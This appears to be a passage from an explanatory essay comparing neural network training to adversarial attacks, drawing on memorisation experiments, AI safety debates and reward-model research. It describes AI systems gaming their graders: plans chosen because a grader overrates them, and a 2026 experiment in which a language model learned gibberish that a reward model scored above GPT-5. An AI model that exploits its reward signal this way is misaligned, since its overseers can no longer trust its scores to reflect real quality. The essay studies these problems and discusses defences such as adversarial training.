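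Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, is the closest thing in training to an attack's budget, and developers can set it as low as they like.

### Constraints and free numbers

A toy model gives the inference its best chance. Suppose that every candidate solution gets some undeserved gain or loss on each image, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and that the program picks the candidate with the best average over K images. If the gains on different images are unrelated, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√K, and the best of n candidates has an undeserved gain of about

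σ √(2 ln n / K).

The gain shrinks with more images, as the inference predicts. But the number of distinct candidates, n, grows roughly exponentially with p, the number of values the program can adjust. ln n is therefore roughly proportional to p, and the gain depends on √(p/K), where K is the number of images. Sharing an exploit across images makes it milder only if the number of images grows faster than the number of adjustable values.

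The table compares these ratios. The last row is a small version of the Inception network.

| What the program adjusts | Adjustable numbers | Images | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort's multi-attack | 150,528 | 160 | 941 |
| Universal perturbation, 2016 base set | 150,528 | 10,000 | 15 |
| ResNet-50's weights, ImageNet | 25.6 million | 1.28 million | 20 |
| Small Inception's weights, CIFAR-10 | 1.65 million | 50,000 | 33 |

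The weights of ResNet-50 have to work on 128 times as many images as the 2016 perturbation did, but the network has 170 times as many weights as the perturbation had pixel values. Measured by the number of images per adjustable value, training is slightly less constrained than a universal attack.

The toy model also assumes that gains on different images are unrelated. If they have a correlation of ρ, averaging over any number of images cannot bring the standard deviation below σ√ρ. Sharing then removes the exploits that depend on individual images and leaves those common to all images at full strength. The strong response to a "sea lion" perturbation, which does not depend on the photograph, is one of these common exploits.

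Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether a large dataset rules out arbitrary solutions. They replaced the labels of the training images with random ones, so a network could only memorize which label went with which image. A small Inception network learned the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but was right on only 9.8% of new images, which is chance level. On ImageNet, Inception-v3 learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

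Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels without changing the training settings, and it took only a small multiple of the usual time. Replacing the photographs with random pixels made the fitting faster, probably because random images differ more from one another than photographs do. Fort found something similar when trying to get near-copies of one picture classified under different labels.

At about 10 bits per label, the ImageNet network stored roughly 12 million bits in about 24 million weights, or half a bit per weight. Fort's perturbation stored about 0.01 bits per colour value. Neither figure is a limit, but weights seem to store an arbitrary list far better than a single input pattern does.

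Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any chosen outputs to n inputs of d values each. The construction works like this:

1. Take one weighted sum of the d values, with weights that give every input a different sum. The inputs now lie at n separate points along a line. This uses d weights.
2. Give each of n hidden units its own bias, so that the first unit is on for all the inputs, the second for all but the first input, and so on along the line. This uses n biases.
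3. Set the n output weights in the same order. The first gives the first input its chosen output. The second corrects the second input and leaves the first alone, because the second unit is off there. Each later weight does the same for the next input.

For ImageNet, this comes to about 2.7 million weights, a tenth of what ResNet-50 has. The hidden units all have the same input weights and differ only in their biases.

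Limits on the weights don't reliably prevent memorisation either. Inception-v3 still learned about 90% of the random ImageNet labels with the usual safeguards against overfitting, including weight decay, but weight decay did stop AlexNet from learning random labels on CIFAR-10.

These results show that a million shared constraints can still leave room for arbitrary solutions, but not that training prefers them. The small Inception network could have merely memorised the correct labels too, but when trained on them without any safeguards, it classified 85.8% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours simple solutions, since on linear models it converges to one with small weights. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) agrees that deep learning has useful built-in preferences, but describes them as "not restrictive enough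 to rule out memorization".

When Zhang and colleagues made only some of the labels random, the networks learned the general pattern from the correct labels and also memorised the wrong ones. Accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The weights evidently contained both a rule and a list of exceptions, which would be much harder to fit into a fixed perturbation.

*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) comes closest to showing what happens to weights when they have to work for more inputs at once. It repeats the random-label experiment with data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of each picture. Each arbitrary label then has to hold for many versions of its picture, much as a printed patch has to work from many views. The networks still memorised the labels, but the extra constraint confined the memorisation to the last layers and led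 the earlier layers to learn features useful for real classification.

### Whether training resembles an attack

Counting solutions cannot determine which ones training finds. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much adversarial examples can help answer that question. Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend), argued in 2023 that training is unlike computer security because it usually involves no adversary looking for flaws. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers it nearly certain that AI will end humanity.

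Pope points out that if a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will soon concentrate on the remaining 1%. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time faces no such opponent, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat the method. Pope accepts that users attack finished systems and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but argues that the possibility of creating an adversary later does not make today's training adversarial.

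The mathematics partly supports Pope. PGD and training follow the same kind of gradient, and PGD is an attack because someone has set its goal to an error. Training on correct labels leads to an odd solution only if that solution lowers the loss. An odd solution may well do so, as the shortcuts in language data show, but training doesn't select for errors as such.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a pessimist called Doomimir replies that any function learned by gradient descent will have "weird squiggles", regions where it gives answers that people would reject. He says these do little harm while inputs are ordinary, but become dangerous later, when a powerful AI optimises over the function and finds them.

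His opponent, Simplicia, answers that many adversarial examples use features that do predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues found, so adversarial training may be able to correct them. She adds that networks learn MNIST digits well from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. This condition holds for random mistakes but can fail when the people grading an AI's answers all make the same mistake, and averaging over a large dataset would not remove those shared errors.

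Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a cleaner example of such a region. Researchers trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and along most of its axes the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, although random sampling practically never hit them. Fitting the same weights to a million points had made the network right almost everywhere, but a search could still find the errors.

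Davis thinks that a judgement that is right on nearly all natural inputs can't safely guide an enormous search through unnatural ones. But he doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky expected the squiggles to persist, while Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would remove them given enough data and a large enough network. In an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from adversarially trained networks also changed what people saw, which Davis thinks slightly favours Christiano. A reader objected in the comments that adversarial training requires someone to define which changes an attacker may make and the right answer after each one. This is easy enough for photographs but may not be for an AI's plans.

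Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that developers should avoid creating an AI that searches for its grader's mistakes. They criticise designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans solely to get a high grade from another part. Such an AI would look for plans that the grader overrates, whatever the grader is meant to measure. They doubt that anyone will build a grader that withstands this search, and they recommend giving the AI the intended goal rather than the goal of getting a high grade.

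Their reasoning relies on the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate to be too high. If all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution, the best-rated of 100 plans is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the best-rated of a million by about 4.9. Averaging over inputs doesn't reduce this error, because the AI chooses each plan for one situation (K = 1 in the terms used for perturbations). An AI whose weights came from a huge, varied dataset could still run this kind of search for every decision, so mildness in training would not carry over to its plans.

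Turner and Baker say their target is how a finished AI makes decisions, not the use of a grader in training. Pope's argument is mainly about training, so the two positions are compatible. Both are relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. Training then adjusts a language model's weights to raise its average reward over many prompts. The reward model corresponds to the attacked network, and the language model's answers correspond to the optimised inputs. Pope acknowledges that learned rewards make it harder to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, since developers don't know exactly what those rewards encourage.

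A language model uses the same weights for every prompt but can write a different answer to each, so it can learn exploits fitted to individual prompts as well as general ones. In one experiment, having to succeed on thousands of prompts did not force a model towards answers that make sense. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained the model on 10,000 prompts without the usual restrictions that keep text natural. On new prompts, it produced gibberish that a leading reward model nearly always scored above GPT-5's answers.

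Developers can use the same kind of search to repair a reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to find poor answers that the reward model scores highly, then adds them to the reward model's training data. This made the reward model more robust, and later training exploited its errors less. The method is adversarial training on answers instead of images, and it deliberately adds the adversary that Pope says ordinary training lacks.
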